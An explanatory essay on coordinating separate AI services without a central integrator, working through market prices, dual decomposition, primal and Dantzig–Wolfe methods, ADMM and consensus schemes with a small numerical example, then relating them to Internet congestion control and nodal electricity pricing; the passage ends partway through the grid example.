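# Prices, dual decomposition and auctions as ways to coordinate AI services without a central integrator

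## What has to be coordinated when work is divided among separate AI services?

Coordinating AI services means settling the tradeoffs among separate AI systems that each do part of a larger job. When a company orders software, for instance, one system may plan the work, another may write the code, and others may test it and write the manual. These systems share a budget and a delivery date, and a mistake in the plan leads to a fault in the code. Somebody or something has to decide how much money and time each part gets.

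The obvious way to coordinate separate AI services is to put a single overseer in charge. Economists and engineers have developed alternatives in which no component has full information about the job, including market prices, auctions and a mathematical technique called dual decomposition. These methods are older than modern AI, but they matter to it because some researchers think it is safer to build AI as many limited services than as one general agent. That argument weakens if the services can only work together under a manager that has full information and directs everything.

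### Bounded services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the case for limited services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Services in his sense typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A bounded AI service is an AI system that does this for a given task. His standard example is translation. The job ends when the system returns the translated text, however much history or chemistry it needed to know to translate correctly.

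Drexler argued against picturing advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world at large. He divides even engineering design into components, though it looks like a job for such an agent because it calls for planning, knowledge of the world and conversation with people. One component talks with the client and turns wishes into a rough concept, and another turns the concept into a technical specification. A core process draws on a library of earlier designs to propose new ones, then simulates and scores them. Further checks compare rival designs before anyone builds one. Each component has a finite task, so pressure to make it faster and cheaper works against any activity outside that task. No component has the job of improving itself or steering the state of the world.

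Drexler also thought that dividing the work would sacrifice little ability. Human organizations already achieve what no individual can by dividing work among their members. Organic chemistry and financial management overlap so little day to day that combining them in one system would gain almost nothing. A single opaque system that did both would have to reproduce the division internally, where nobody could inspect it. When the parts are separate and open to inspection, developers can test them individually, reuse the reliable ones and have competing systems check each other's work. He did not call the result safe, because bad actors could use the services and harmful agent-like behaviour could arise from the way services interact.

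The economist Robin Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* collects several objections to the idea that work can be divided neatly among AI services. Rohin Shah expected a single integrated agent to outperform composed services at most tasks once anyone could build one, and another critic pointed out that many complex tasks do not separate easily into subtasks. Both objections are partly about coordination, because the more the parts of a task depend on one another, the harder it is to keep them separate.

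Drexler's report described distinct networks for translating, recognizing faces and playing Go. Developers now usually start from a foundation model, a large model trained on very broad data, and adapt it to a task with further training or written instructions. The same model can serve as planner, programmer and reviewer. The scope of a service therefore depends less on the underlying model's ability than on the task, tools and budget that a developer gives it. Copies of one model may also repeat each other's errors, which makes them weaker checks on one another than Drexler's separate systems would have been.

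Work remained divided despite all this. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler observes that systems with many components have become dominant and that orchestrating them has become central. His model is the large institution, whose units carry out tasks with defined scopes and budgets. This leaves open who sets the budgets.

### What the parts still share

A coupling constraint is a limit or requirement that ties separate parts of a problem together. The simplest example is a shared stock of compute, meaning processor time or the money to pay for it. Any compute the coding service uses is unavailable to the testing service. A shared deadline works similarly when the services run one after another. If a customer must have an answer within two seconds and the search takes one and a half, everything else has to fit into the remaining half second.

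Services also share an allowance for error. Suppose five services work in a chain, their errors are independent, and the client accepts up to one faulty result in twenty. The chain meets that standard if each service is right 99 percent of the time, since 0.99⁵ is about 0.951. It also does so if one difficult step is right only 97 percent of the time and the other four are right 99.5 percent of the time. Which arrangement is better depends on how much each service must spend to be accurate, and no single service has that information for the whole chain.

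Quality also has to be coordinated, because each service builds on the work of the one before. A shared budget only limits the services' total use, whereas the quality of earlier work changes the value of later work. An hour of testing, for example, has little value if the code solves the wrong problem. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of agent designs, describes errors that compound over long runs and that developers struggle to trace to a particular component. It also treats the tradeoff between cost and delay as central, because a job with many steps can require many calls to a model.

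### The integrator

An integrator is a person or component that sees all the parts of a job and settles the tradeoffs between them. In current AI systems, the integrator is usually an orchestrator, a language model that splits a task, assigns the pieces to other models and combines the results. *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing inconsistent behaviour in agents, lists this design as one of the most widely used. The orchestrator also monitors progress and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop.

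A central integrator is attractive because it sees all the work, so it can compare an hour of testing with an hour of coding and cut a part that no longer serves the whole. But the whole project then depends on the integrator. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that if the orchestrator divides a task badly or picks the wrong specialist, the error reaches every system downstream, and those systems generally cannot see enough of the task to notice.

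Some evidence suggests that orchestrators are the weak point. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced failures in four kinds of multi-agent system, for research, coding, web browsing and document retrieval. It attributed only 32.4 percent of the failures to the models that carried out the subtasks, and a substantial majority to the orchestrator. The paper's explanation is that each worker's output adds to the text the orchestrator has to take into account, which makes its next choice less certain.

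To measure this, Zhu and colleagues computed the entropy, −Σ p·log₂ p, of the probabilities p that an orchestrator assigns to each worker as the right one to call next. With seven workers, as in their experiments, entropy runs from 0, when the choice is certain, to about 2.8, when all seven are equally likely. They fitted a curve with two parts. One oscillates and dies down as the task gets solved, and the other, β·ln(t + 1), keeps rising with the number of steps t. A larger β means accumulated text does more harm. Models built for long reasoning often did badly as orchestrators even though they excelled at isolated tasks.

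The failure count may overstate how often the orchestrator is at fault. An orchestrator is involved in every decision, so an investigator will find it easier to trace trouble to the orchestrator than to any one worker. We also can't tell from the count how the same jobs would have gone without an orchestrator.

Full information does not guarantee a good allocation either. In *ZEBRA*, Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026) built a pipeline that plans a programming task, breaks it down, writes the code and refines it on a fixed budget. In one version, a language model set the budget for each phase. In the other, the same model only estimated how quality in each phase would rise with spending, and a conventional algorithm computed the split by searching for a single price on the budget. Both versions received half of what the pipeline would have spent without a limit. On 150 problems, the model's own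 split kept 88.1 percent of the unconstrained score, and the better of two computed splits kept 94.4 percent. The model was GPT-4o, which is now old, and a newer model may well divide money more sensibly. Even so, the comparison distinguishes having the information from having a sound way to weigh it. ZEBRA's controller still has to estimate how spending affects quality in every phase, which is practical when one developer runs the whole pipeline.

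Another worry is that the integrator of a large system of services would be powerful, since it would hold more information than any other component and direct all the resources. If it is itself an AI, it begins to resemble the general agent that Drexler hoped to make unnecessary. Drexler's partial answer is that coordination is just another service, and that managing a chemical plant requires only a little of the knowledge that its chemists and accountants use. If he is right, services can be coordinated with rather little knowledge. Price mechanisms need the least. They may need no more than a coordinator, a component that announces and updates prices using only total demand and supply, without information about how each service works.

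Sometimes no integrator is available. A business may rent translation from one firm, search from another and processors from a third. These firms have little reason to disclose their costs to an outsider, and no outsider has the authority to direct all three.

### A market for software

Drexler had worked on this situation three decades before his report on services. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), he and the computer scientist Mark Miller considered networks on which software serves owners with different goals. They proposed agoric systems, named after the Greek *agora*, a meeting and market place. The participants are software objects, programs of any size that keep their data private and communicate by messages. Hardware owners charge objects for processing and storage. Each object passes its costs on to the objects it serves, perhaps with a royalty for its author, until a human user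 pays the bill. If the user also owns the machine, the money only circulates, but it still provides information about costs.

Suppose an object can either store a result or recompute it for each request. It should store the result when storage costs less than recomputing it for the expected number of requests. When memory becomes scarce, its price rises, and objects throughout the system discard their least useful stored results, even though none of them has information about total memory. Processor time can also be sold with a deadline. An object could buy the right to a certain amount of processor time within a certain period, and pay less than for a particular slot because the seller can choose when in that period to provide it.

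A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering*, worked out the payments. Landlords set storage rents by auction. An object covers its rent from the fees it earns and from retainers paid by other objects that want it kept available. Landlords evict objects that cannot pay, which clears unused data out of memory. Each slice of processor time goes to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. A program that is not running cannot raise its bid, so the paper proposes "escalators" that raise waiting bids automatically at fixed rates, ensuring that any program with enough money eventually gets its turn.

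These designs existed only on paper. Miller and Drexler could cite laboratory auctions, some among people and some among simple programs, in which prices had come close to the efficient prices of economic theory, but they also had to explain why nobody had yet built an agoric system. Hanson reads the 2019 report as a continuation of their vision. The two are clearly similar, although none of the report's forty section titles mentions a price or a market.

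### Twelve units for three services

As an example of the allocation problem, suppose three services share 12 units of compute. A service that receives x units produces a gain of a·x − x²/2, where a is 10 for service 1, 8 for service 2 and 6 for service 3. The marginal gain is a − x, so it falls steadily as the service gets more compute. With no limit, each service would use compute until more of it added nothing, at x = a. Together they would use 24 units, twice the amount available.

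| Way of dividing | Units to services 1, 2, 3 | Gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, in order | 10, 2, 0 | 50, 14, 0 | 64 |
| Equal split | 4, 4, 4 | 32, 24, 16 | 72 |
| Best split | 6, 4, 2 | 42, 24, 10 | 76 |

The equal split falls short because extra compute adds more to the total in some services than in others. At four units each, the marginal gain from compute is 6 per unit in service 1 and 2 per unit in service 3. Moving one unit from service 3 to service 1 raises the total from 72 to 75, and moving a second raises it to 76. Moving a third would lower it to 75.

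This example is easy because compute can be divided into any amounts, each service gains less from every additional unit, and no service's output affects the value of another's. An integrator with all three values of a could quickly find the best split. How could the services still arrive at 6, 4 and 2 if each had only its own value of a and no component had all three?

With a market price, every service would pay the same amount per unit and decide how much to buy. Dual decomposition turns this into a procedure. It splits the joint problem into separate ones by putting a price on the shared resource, and a coordinator adjusts that price until total use fits the supply. An auction collects bids from the services and allocates the compute by a rule given to all of them in advance.

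## How can a price do the work of an overseer?

The best split of the 12 units of compute gives all three services the same marginal gain. With a equal to 10, 8 and 6 and shares x of 6, 4 and 2, the marginal gain a − x is 4 for each service. If compute costs 4 per unit, each service buys until another unit would add less than it costs, so the services buy 6, 4 and 2 without comparing themselves with one another. An overseer who knew this price could leave the split to the services. Dual decomposition can find the price when nobody has all three gain curves.

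### Splitting the problem

Let fᵢ(xᵢ) be the gain that service i gets from xᵢ units, and let C be the capacity, here 12. The joint problem is:

maximize f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃), subject to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ C and no xᵢ below zero.

Without the limit on the total, this would be three unrelated problems. The method therefore drops the limit and puts a charge in its place. The result is the Lagrangian:

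L(x, λ) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + λ·(C − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

The number λ, the multiplier, is zero or more. If the services together use more than C, the last term subtracts λ for every unit over the limit. If they use less, it adds λ for every unit left. The same expression in a different order is:

L(x, λ) = [f₁(x₁) − λx₁] + [f₂(x₂) − λx₂] + [f₃(x₃) − λx₃] + λC

Each bracket now contains only one service's quantity and equals that service's gain minus its bill at a price of λ per unit. Once λ is given, every service can maximize its own bracket on its own machine, at the same time as the others. The term λC does not depend on their choices. Palomar (2020), in *Alternative Decompositions for Distributed Maximization of Network Utility*, derives the same separation for users who share a communication network's capacity.

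The separation works because the total gain is the sum of the services' gains and the total use is the sum of their uses. If the second service's gain also depended on x₁, its bracket would contain the first service's decision.

The dual function g(λ) is the largest value that the Lagrangian can take at a given price. To compute it, let every service choose its best quantity, add up what they have left after paying, and add λC. In the example, a service asks for max(0, a − λ) units and, if it buys anything, is left with (a − λ)²/2. As long as the price is at most 6, so that all three buy, this gives:

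g(λ) = ½·[(10 − λ)² + (8 − λ)² + (6 − λ)²] + 12λ = 76 + 1.5·(λ − 4)²

The dual function is smallest at a price of 4, where it equals 76, the total gain from the best split.

### Why the two numbers agree

Take any price λ ≥ 0 and any plan that fits within the capacity. The plan leaves C − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ units unused, which is zero or more, so adding λ times that amount cannot lower the total. The plan's gain is therefore at most L(x, λ), which is at most g(λ). If V is the best total that any plan can reach, then:

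V ≤ g(λ) for every λ ≥ 0

This is weak duality. It means that every price, even a bad one, gives a ceiling on what the services can achieve together. A price of 0 gives a ceiling of 100, which is what they would gain with unlimited compute. A price of 2.4 gives 79.84. The tightest ceiling comes from the price that makes g as small as possible, and strong duality is the case in which that ceiling is exact:

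V = min g(λ) over all λ ≥ 0

Boyd and Vandenberghe prove in *Convex Optimization* that weak duality always holds, whereas strong duality holds for most convex problems but not in general. The problem here is convex if quantities are divisible and there are no increasing returns, so that a mixture of two feasible plans is feasible and at least as good as the average of their values. Strong duality is then guaranteed if some plan satisfies the limits with room to spare, as giving each service one unit does here, leaving nine units unused. Where strong duality fails, as it often does with indivisible jobs, the difference between the lowest ceiling and the value of the best plan is called the duality gap.

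Even when a problem is not convex, if the services' requests at some price add up to the capacity, the resulting allocation is optimal. Everett introduced the method in this general form in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963). He called it "fail-safe" because multipliers may fail to produce a solution, but any solution they do produce is a true one. Even a price that is wrong for the actual capacity gives the best division of whatever total the services request. In the example, at a price of 2.4 the services ask for 7.6, 5.6 and 3.6 units, or 16.8 in all. That exceeds the capacity, but it is the best way to divide 16.8 units. Any better division would have the same total bill, so at least one service would gain more net of its own bill and would have asked for that amount instead.

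### What the multiplier measures

Economists call λ a shadow price, the rate at which total value rises with a small increase in the shared resource. In the example, a tenth of a unit more compute raises the best total from 76 to about 76.4, a rate of 3.98 per unit. A whole extra unit adds 3.83, because additional compute adds less value as the amount grows.

Weak duality also determines the direction of the error when someone uses the price to value larger changes in capacity. At the old price of 4, the upper bound on total value for a new capacity C′ is 76 + 4·(C′ − 12). Extra compute can't be worth more than 4 per unit, and losing compute reduces the total value by at least 4 per unit (4.17 if one unit is lost). If an outside supplier offers more processors at 5 per unit, the owner of these services can refuse without asking what any of them would do with the processors.

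A resource that the services don't use up has a shadow price of zero. If 30 units were available, the three services would take only the 24 they can use, and another unit would be worth nothing. If the best price is above zero, the services use the whole capacity.

### Finding the price by trial

The coordinator starts with a guess and corrects it. It announces λ, the services reply with the quantities they want, and the coordinator applies the rule:

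λ ← λ + α·(total demand − capacity)

If the result is negative, it sets the price to zero. The step size α determines how strongly the price responds to a shortage or surplus. The rule moves the price downhill on g because the slope of g at any price is capacity minus total demand. With α = 0.2 and a starting price of 0, the example runs as follows.

| Price | Demands of services 1, 2, 3 | Total demand | Excess over 12 | Ceiling g(λ) |
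|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 8, 6 | 24 | 12 | 100 |
| 2.4 | 7.6, 5.6, 3.6 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 79.84 |
| 3.36 | 6.64, 4.64, 2.64 | 13.92 | 1.92 | 76.61 |
| 3.744 | 6.256, 4.256, 2.256 | 12.768 | 0.768 | 76.10 |
| approaching 4 | 6, 4, 2 | 12 | 0 | 76 |

While all three services are buying, each update multiplies the price's distance from 4 by the same factor. Total demand is 24 − 3λ, so excess demand is 3·(4 − λ) and the factor is 1 − 3α. It is 0.4 when α = 0.2 and 0 when α = 1/3, in which case the price reaches 4 in one step. If α is between 1/3 and 2/3, the price overshoots 4, but by less each time.

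When α is above 2/3, the price no longer settles. While all three services are buying, each update moves the price past 4 and leaves it farther from 4 than before. The swings stop growing only because services drop out at high prices, which makes total demand less responsive. With α = 0.8, the price goes from 0 to 9.6, falls to 0.32, jumps to 9.15 and ends up alternating between 0.25 and 9.25. The services ask for 23.25 units at the low price and 0.75 at the high price, so capacity is alternately far too small and almost unused.

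The threshold depends on how strongly demand responds to the price. With 300 services like these, each unit of price would cut total demand by 300 instead of 3, so α would have to be a hundred times smaller. The coordinator therefore needs to know roughly how responsive the services are, but it needs no details of any one of them. The coordinator can instead shrink the step over time. Palomar gives the rule α = (1 + m)/(t + m) for round t, where m is a fixed number. With this rule, the best value found converges to the optimum under weaker assumptions than a constant step requires.

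The number of rounds needed varies a good deal. In *Notes on Decomposition Methods*, Boyd, Xiao and colleagues (2008) tested the method on two subproblems with 20 variables each and two shared limits. After about five price changes, the ceiling from the prices was already very close to the value of a workable plan. They also warn that decentralized methods can be much slower than central ones, but add that people may still prefer them for other reasons.

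The services may request more than the machine can supply until the price is right. In every round in the table before the limit, they ask for more than 12 units in total, so the machine would run out if they started work. One remedy is for the coordinator to cut all requests by the same proportion. At a price of 2.4 this means multiplying them by 12/16.8, which leaves about 5.43, 4 and 2.57 units and a total gain of 75.67. The ceiling at that price is 79.84, so further bargaining could add at most 4.17. One round later the range is 75.92 to 76.61, and stopping there would be sensible if each round took much time or computation. Computing this range requires the services to report their gains as well as their demands.

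### What each party has to know

*Distributed Optimization and Statistical Learning via the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (Boyd, Parikh and colleagues, 2011) describes rounds in which a coordinator gathers demands, updates the price and broadcasts it. The coordinator calculates each new price from the capacity, the step size and total demand. Each service has its own gain curve and receives only the price.

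The coordinator in the example needs only the sum of the services' demands to set the price. If it received each demand separately, service 1's request for 10 units at a price of 0 would reveal that service's value of a. If the requests are added together before they reach the coordinator, it learns that the three values of a total 24, but not the individual values.

When services share several resources, each resource has its own price, which is updated separately. A service that uses compute and memory but no web searches needs to know only the prices of compute and memory, however many other resources the system contains.

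The procedure closely resembles *tâtonnement*, the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras's term for the process by which he thought markets grope towards an equilibrium. In the usual textbook version, an auctioneer calls out prices and traders reply with the amounts they would buy or sell. Nobody trades until supply equals demand for every good. Uzawa's *Market Mechanisms and Mathematical Programming* (1960) used two versions of this process to solve optimization problems, building on work by the economists Paul Samuelson, Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz. The 2011 monograph by Boyd and colleagues calls dual decomposition the simplest algorithmic expression of tâtonnement.

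A ban on trading until the price settles is unrealistic in a real market, where people buy and sell at whatever prices are on offer. The ban is easier to enforce in software, because a coordinator can hold back all the compute for the few rounds it takes to find a price, provided the services can work out their demands much faster than they can do the jobs.

### When one service builds on another's work

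A shared budget is the easy case. Coordination is harder when one service's gain depends on the quality of another's work, because a term such as f₂ then contains a quantity that another service decides. Prices can still work if each of the two services gets its own copy of that quantity, the copies are required to be equal, and a price is put on the difference between them.

Suppose a planning service can check its plan to a thoroughness y at a cost of y², and a coding service gains 6y − y²/2 from a plan of that thoroughness. The coding service pays the planning service a price ν per unit of thoroughness. The planning service then chooses a thoroughness of ν/2, and the coding service chooses 6 − ν. These agree when ν is 4 and y is 2, which also maximizes the coding gain minus the planning cost. Without payment, the planning service would do no checking. In their lecture notes, Boyd and colleagues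 interpret the two copies of a shared variable as the amount one unit generates and the amount another consumes, so requiring them to be equal means matching supply and demand. In circuit design, one application they give, each subcircuit chooses its own values for the connections to its neighbours, and prices bring those values into agreement.

Researchers in language processing used the same device to make separate programs agree. Rush and Collins (2012), in *A Tutorial on Dual Decomposition and Lagrangian Relaxation for Inference*, explain how to combine a program that finds the grammatical structure of a sentence with one that labels each word's part of speech. Solving both tasks jointly is slow, but each program is fast alone. The method runs them separately, compares their answers, and adjusts multipliers that lower the score of each disputed choice in one program and raise it in the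 other. If the answers agree, they are provably the best joint solution. Agreement isn't guaranteed, because sentence structures are discrete choices and a duality gap can remain.

### Sending quantities instead of prices

Primal decomposition reverses the messages. The coordinator assigns each service a quantity, and the service reports its marginal value, the value one more small unit would add. The coordinator then moves units from services with low marginal values to those with high ones. Starting from four units each, the three services report marginal values of 6, 4 and 2, which average 4. If the coordinator changes each service's share by half the difference between its marginal value and the average, the split becomes 5, 4 and 3, then 5.5, 4 and 2.5, and approaches 6, 4 and 2. The total gain rises from 72 to 75 and then to 75.75.

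Each of those splits uses exactly 12 units, so the services can start work at once and the coordinator can stop at any time. *Duality and Decomposition Techniques* (Lu, Combes and Proutiere, 2013) contrasts this with dual decomposition, whose intermediate answers can break the limits. But the coordinator has to know each service's marginal value and tell each one what it may use. That makes it more like an integrator, though it still doesn't need to understand the services' work.

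Another approach, the Dantzig–Wolfe method, suits services whose response to a price is all or nothing. The mathematicians George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe published it in 1960 for linear problems. Suppose a service gains 5 from each unit, up to ten units, but only four are available. Below a price of 5 it asks for ten units, and above 5 it asks for none. The best price is 5, but at that price the service is indifferent, so announcing it gives the service no reason to request exactly four. The coordinator therefore stores both earlier proposals, "ten units, gain 50" and "no units, gain 0", and computes the best mixture that fits. Forty percent of the first proposal gives four units and a gain of 20. The mixture yields new prices, which may lead to new proposals, and the process ends after a finite number of rounds. The coordinator has to store every proposal with its value, and at the end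 it assigns the mixture directly instead of relying on the price.

The alternating direction method of multipliers, or ADMM, which dates from the 1970s, stabilizes the price in a different way. An older method added a penalty on the square of the total excess. This made convergence more reliable but undid the separation, since squaring a sum produces products such as x₁·x₂. ADMM lets each service work against the others' most recent answers instead. The coordinator announces the price and also the average excess e, which is total excess divided by the number of services. A service that last asked for x′ units now chooses x to maximize:

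f(x) − λx − (ρ/2)·(x − (x′ − e))²

The added term penalizes each participant for deviating from a target, which is its request from the last round minus an equal share of the excess. The coordinator then adds ρ times the new average excess to the price. In their 2011 monograph, Boyd and colleagues interpret the penalty as each participant's commitment to help clear the market.

With the three services and ρ = 2.4, the price moves by 0.8 for each unit of total excess, the same step that made plain dual decomposition swing between 0.25 and 9.25. Under ADMM, starting from an equal split and a price of 0, the price goes 0, 2.82, 3.65, 3.90 and never overshoots. The shares take longer to settle, and after three rounds service 1 requests about 5.4 units, well short of 6. ADMM also handles the all-or-nothing service. With ρ = 1 and a starting price of 0, that service requests nine units, the price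 moves to 5, and the service then requests exactly four.

| Method | Each service receives | Each service sends | The coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual decomposition | A price | The quantity it wants | Adds up demand and adjusts the price |
| Primal decomposition | A quantity | Its marginal value | Moves units towards higher marginal values |
| Dantzig–Wolfe | A price | A proposal and its value | Stores proposals and computes the best mixture |
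| ADMM | A price and the average excess | The quantity it wants | Averages demand and adjusts the price |
| Consensus on prices | Its neighbours' copies of the price | Its own copy of the price | Does not exist |

### Doing without the coordinator

Even a coordinator with so little information is a single point that every message must pass through. In a consensus scheme, each service instead keeps its own copy of the price. It repeatedly averages that copy with its neighbours' copies and adjusts the result according to its own demand.

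Suppose each of the three services is responsible for four units, a third of the capacity. At a price of 0 they demand 10, 8 and 6 units, so they exceed their shares by 6, 4 and 2. If each raises its copy of the price by 0.6 times its own excess, the copies become 3.6, 2.4 and 1.2. Their average is 2.4, the price the coordinator announced in its second round. As long as all three keep buying, the average continues to match the coordinator's price as it moves towards 4.

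If the services average all three copies of the price in every round and keep the step at 0.6, the copies settle at 4.75, 4 and 3.25 instead of at a single price. The services then take 5.25, 4 and 2.75 units. That fits the capacity but gains only 75.44, because the service with the most use for compute pays too much for it. Smaller steps bring the copies closer together but slow the process.

Ordinary versions of the scheme can produce requests that oscillate wildly, which is dangerous if anybody acts on them before the process ends. *Distributed Dual Subgradient Methods with Averaging and Applications to Grid Optimization* (Liu, Bose and colleagues, 2024) studies a version in which each participant averages its successive answers as it goes, so that its latest answer is usable. The paper proves that, after T rounds, a measure combining lost value and violated limits is at most a constant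 divided by √T, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The constant is larger when the network has few connections, because a change in one copy then takes longer to reach the others.

In simulations on electricity networks by Liu and colleagues, the scheme kept up with changing conditions on small networks, but less well as the number of participants grew. They recommend grouping participants, or going back to a coordinator, when speed matters most. For AI services, the choice probably depends on whether anybody trusts a common coordinator. If one company runs all the services, it gains little by removing the component that adds up their demands.

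### A budget that has to last

So far the services have all shared the budget at the same time, but often one budget has to cover several episodes, which are separate runs that happen one after another. Suppose the three gain curves belong to jobs on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday that share the 12 units. If Monday's job treats compute as free, it takes 10 units and leaves 2 for Tuesday and Wednesday.

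The days are connected by the remaining budget, which is the state of the system. The lecture notes by Boyd and colleagues explain that, in control problems generally, the decisions before and after a given moment are separate problems once the state at that moment is given. But the remaining budget alone is not enough to decide well. Suppose Monday's job has used its proper 6 units and 6 are left. If Tuesday's job uses all 6, Wednesday's job gets nothing and the total falls from 76 to 72. If Monday's run also stored the price of 4, which shows what a unit is worth elsewhere, Tuesday's job can use that price to take 4 units and leave 2, without any record of what Monday's job was.

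The price is hard to find on Monday because the coordinator can't yet get a response from Wednesday's job. It usually relies on a forecast instead, perhaps based on the demands of similar past jobs. ZEBRA's estimates for the phases of a programming job were forecasts of this kind.

Suppose Wednesday's job has an a of 9 instead of the forecast 6. The right price for all three days would have been 5, with a total gain of 85. If the first two jobs use the stored price of 4, only 2 units remain for Wednesday and the total is 82. If the coordinator learns of the higher a on Monday evening, it can recompute the price for the remaining 6 units as 5.5, which raises the total to 84.25. If Wednesday's a is instead only 3, the job will use nothing at a price of 4, and 2 units will expire that could have produced a gain of 4. The coordinator should therefore revise the stored price as jobs arrive and,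 near the end of the budget period, lower it to whatever level uses up the remaining units.

### What has to exist before the first price

Finding out which limits matter is a separate job from pricing them, and in these examples it was done before the coordinator started. Somebody had already decided that compute was the scarce resource, that there were 12 units of it, and that a unit meant the same thing to every service. If the real bottleneck had been the code reviewer's time, the price of compute would still have settled at 4, and unreviewed code would have piled up.

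Somebody had also put the three gains on a common scale and decided to add them. That choice affects the answer as much as the capacity does. If the customer cares twice as much about service 3's work, its gain doubles to 12x − x², the price settles at 4.8, and service 3 gets 3.6 units instead of 2. The updates converge equally well under both weightings, so the coordinator cannot determine which one the customer would want.

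Each service also needs to know its own gain curve, at least well enough to report how much it would use at a given price. A service that has never done a similar job may be unable to do this. The price is also right only if the services report truthfully, and a separately owned service may have reason not to.

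## Where do prices already coordinate engineered systems?

Several large systems already rely on prices, with very different amounts of central control. The Internet shares out its capacity with nobody in charge. In a power grid, a single operator computes a price for every point of connection. Google has auctioned computing capacity to its own engineers, and the teams that built instruments for a NASA spacecraft traded mass and power allowances among themselves.

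### Congestion on the Internet

Computers send data over the Internet in small blocks called packets. When too many packets arrive at a link they queue, and if the queue gets too long the equipment discards some. Senders respond according to a set of rules called the Transmission Control Protocol, or TCP. In classic TCP, each sender has a window, the number of packets it may have in transit at once. The sender adds about one packet to the window in every round trip without a loss, and halves the window when a packet is lost.

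Suppose the network loses a small fraction q of packets. With a window of w, each packet that arrives adds 1/w to the window and each lost packet removes w/2. These balance when 1/w = q·w/2, which gives:

w = √(2/q)

A loss rate of 2 percent supports a window of 10 packets, and a loss rate of 0.5 percent supports 20. If the window is w packets and a round trip takes T seconds, the sending rate is x = w/T. The sender therefore resembles a buyer who takes less as the price rises, with the loss rate as the price. We can work out this buyer's gain curve, although no programmer wrote it into TCP. A buyer stops where marginal gain equals price, so the marginal gain at rate x must be 2/(T²x²), which is the slope of the curve −2/(T²x).

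Van Jacobson and others added congestion control to TCP in the late 1980s, after overload had brought parts of the network almost to a halt. About a decade later, Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, analysed two classes of algorithm that generalize TCP's pattern of gradual increase and sharp decrease. They proved that the rates settle at a network-wide optimum characterized by proportional fairness. An allocation is proportionally fair if, in a move to any other feasible allocation, the percentage changes in the senders' rates add up to zero or less. Maximizing the senders' total benefit produces such an allocation when each sender's benefit is the logarithm of its rate.

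Suppose two links can each carry 12 units. One sender's route uses both links, and two other senders each use a different one. The proportionally fair split gives 4 units to the long route and 8 to each short one. If each sender's gain is the logarithm of its rate x, its marginal gain is 1/x, so a price of 1/8 per unit on each link leads the short-route senders to choose 8. The long-route sender pays both prices, a total of 1/4 per unit, and chooses 4. This split carries 20 units in total, compared with 18 if every sender gets 6. The maximum is 24, which requires giving the long route nothing.

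ICIR's annotated reading list *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion* describes the 1998 algorithms as similar to those in TCP. They differ in that the gain curve derived above isn't a logarithm. The curve also depends on the round-trip time T, so at the same loss rate, a sender with half the round-trip time sends twice as fast.

Low and Lapsley (1999), in *Optimization Flow Control—I*, made the prices explicit. They treated links and senders as processors in a distributed computer that solves the dual problem. Each link adjusts its own price to the traffic it carries, much as the coordinator did for the 12 units of compute, and each sender picks the rate that maximizes its utility minus its bandwidth cost. A link needs to know only its own traffic and capacity, and a sender only the total price along its route. Their model allows for long and changing delays between links and senders,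 although Karbowski (2002), in *Correction to Low and Lapsley's article*, found an error that left one proof incomplete and proposed a repair.

A practical problem with their method was that links had no way to send prices to senders. Athuraliya and Low, in *Price Computation in Random Early Marking (REM)*, describe a version that needs only a single bit of feedback. Each link marks packets at random, leaving a packet unmarked with probability φ^(−p), where p is the link's price and φ is a fixed number above 1. These probabilities multiply along a route, so the prices add. If φ = 2 and a route has two links priced at 1 and 2, one packet in eight arrives unmarked, and the sender can infer a total price of 3 without finding out which links are busy.

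These results are theorems about models, and nobody has measured the total gain of the Internet's users. Measuring it would be hard because the gain curves are derived from the senders' rules, not from the users' preferences. Nearly any rule that slows senders down as congestion rises is optimal for some set of curves. A surgeon's video link and an overnight backup can have the same curve, however much they differ in worth to the people involved. The interpretation does explain how millions of senders arrive at compatible rates even though no component has information about the whole network.

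CUBIC, now the usual default, still reacts to loss but increases its window along a different curve from earlier algorithms. Google's BBR estimates the available bandwidth and round-trip time directly, so the comparison with a buyer fits it less well. Central control is mostly limited to the algorithms themselves, which standards groups publish and a few operating system makers install. Senders pay no money, and one that ignored congestion could take capacity from the others.

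### Electricity grids

The price of electricity in much of the United States varies by node, a point where generators or customers connect to the grid. An operator such as PJM, which covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, collects generators' offers and searches for the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading any line. Its plan must satisfy a power balance at each node:

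generation − consumption = power leaving over the lines

The node's price is the multiplier on this constraint, which is the cost of supplying one more megawatt there. PJM recalculates its real-time prices every five minutes.

A small example shows why setting these prices requires information about the whole network. Three identical lines join three nodes in a triangle, and we ignore losses. Generator 1 charges $20 per megawatt-hour, generator 2 charges $50, and a city at node 3 uses 90 megawatts. Power spreads over every available path, so two thirds of what each generator supplies to the city takes the direct line and one third goes through the other generator's node. If the line from node 1 to the city can carry only 50 megawatts, the cheapest plan is to take 60 megawatts from generator 1 and 30 from generator 2. That line then carries 40 megawatts from generator 1 and 10 from generator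 2, which adds up to its limit of 50.

Now the city needs one more megawatt. Generator 1 can't supply it because the line is full, and generator 2 can't supply it alone because a third of its extra power would use the same line. The operator has to raise generator 2's output by two megawatts and cut generator 1's by one, which costs 2 × $50 − $20 = $80. The price in the city is therefore $80, although neither generator charges more than $50.

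At these prices the city pays $7,200 an hour and the generators receive $2,700. The remaining $4,500 is the value of the congested line's 50 megawatts of capacity, since one more megawatt would save $90 an hour. Operators generally pass this surplus to holders of financial rights linked to congestion.

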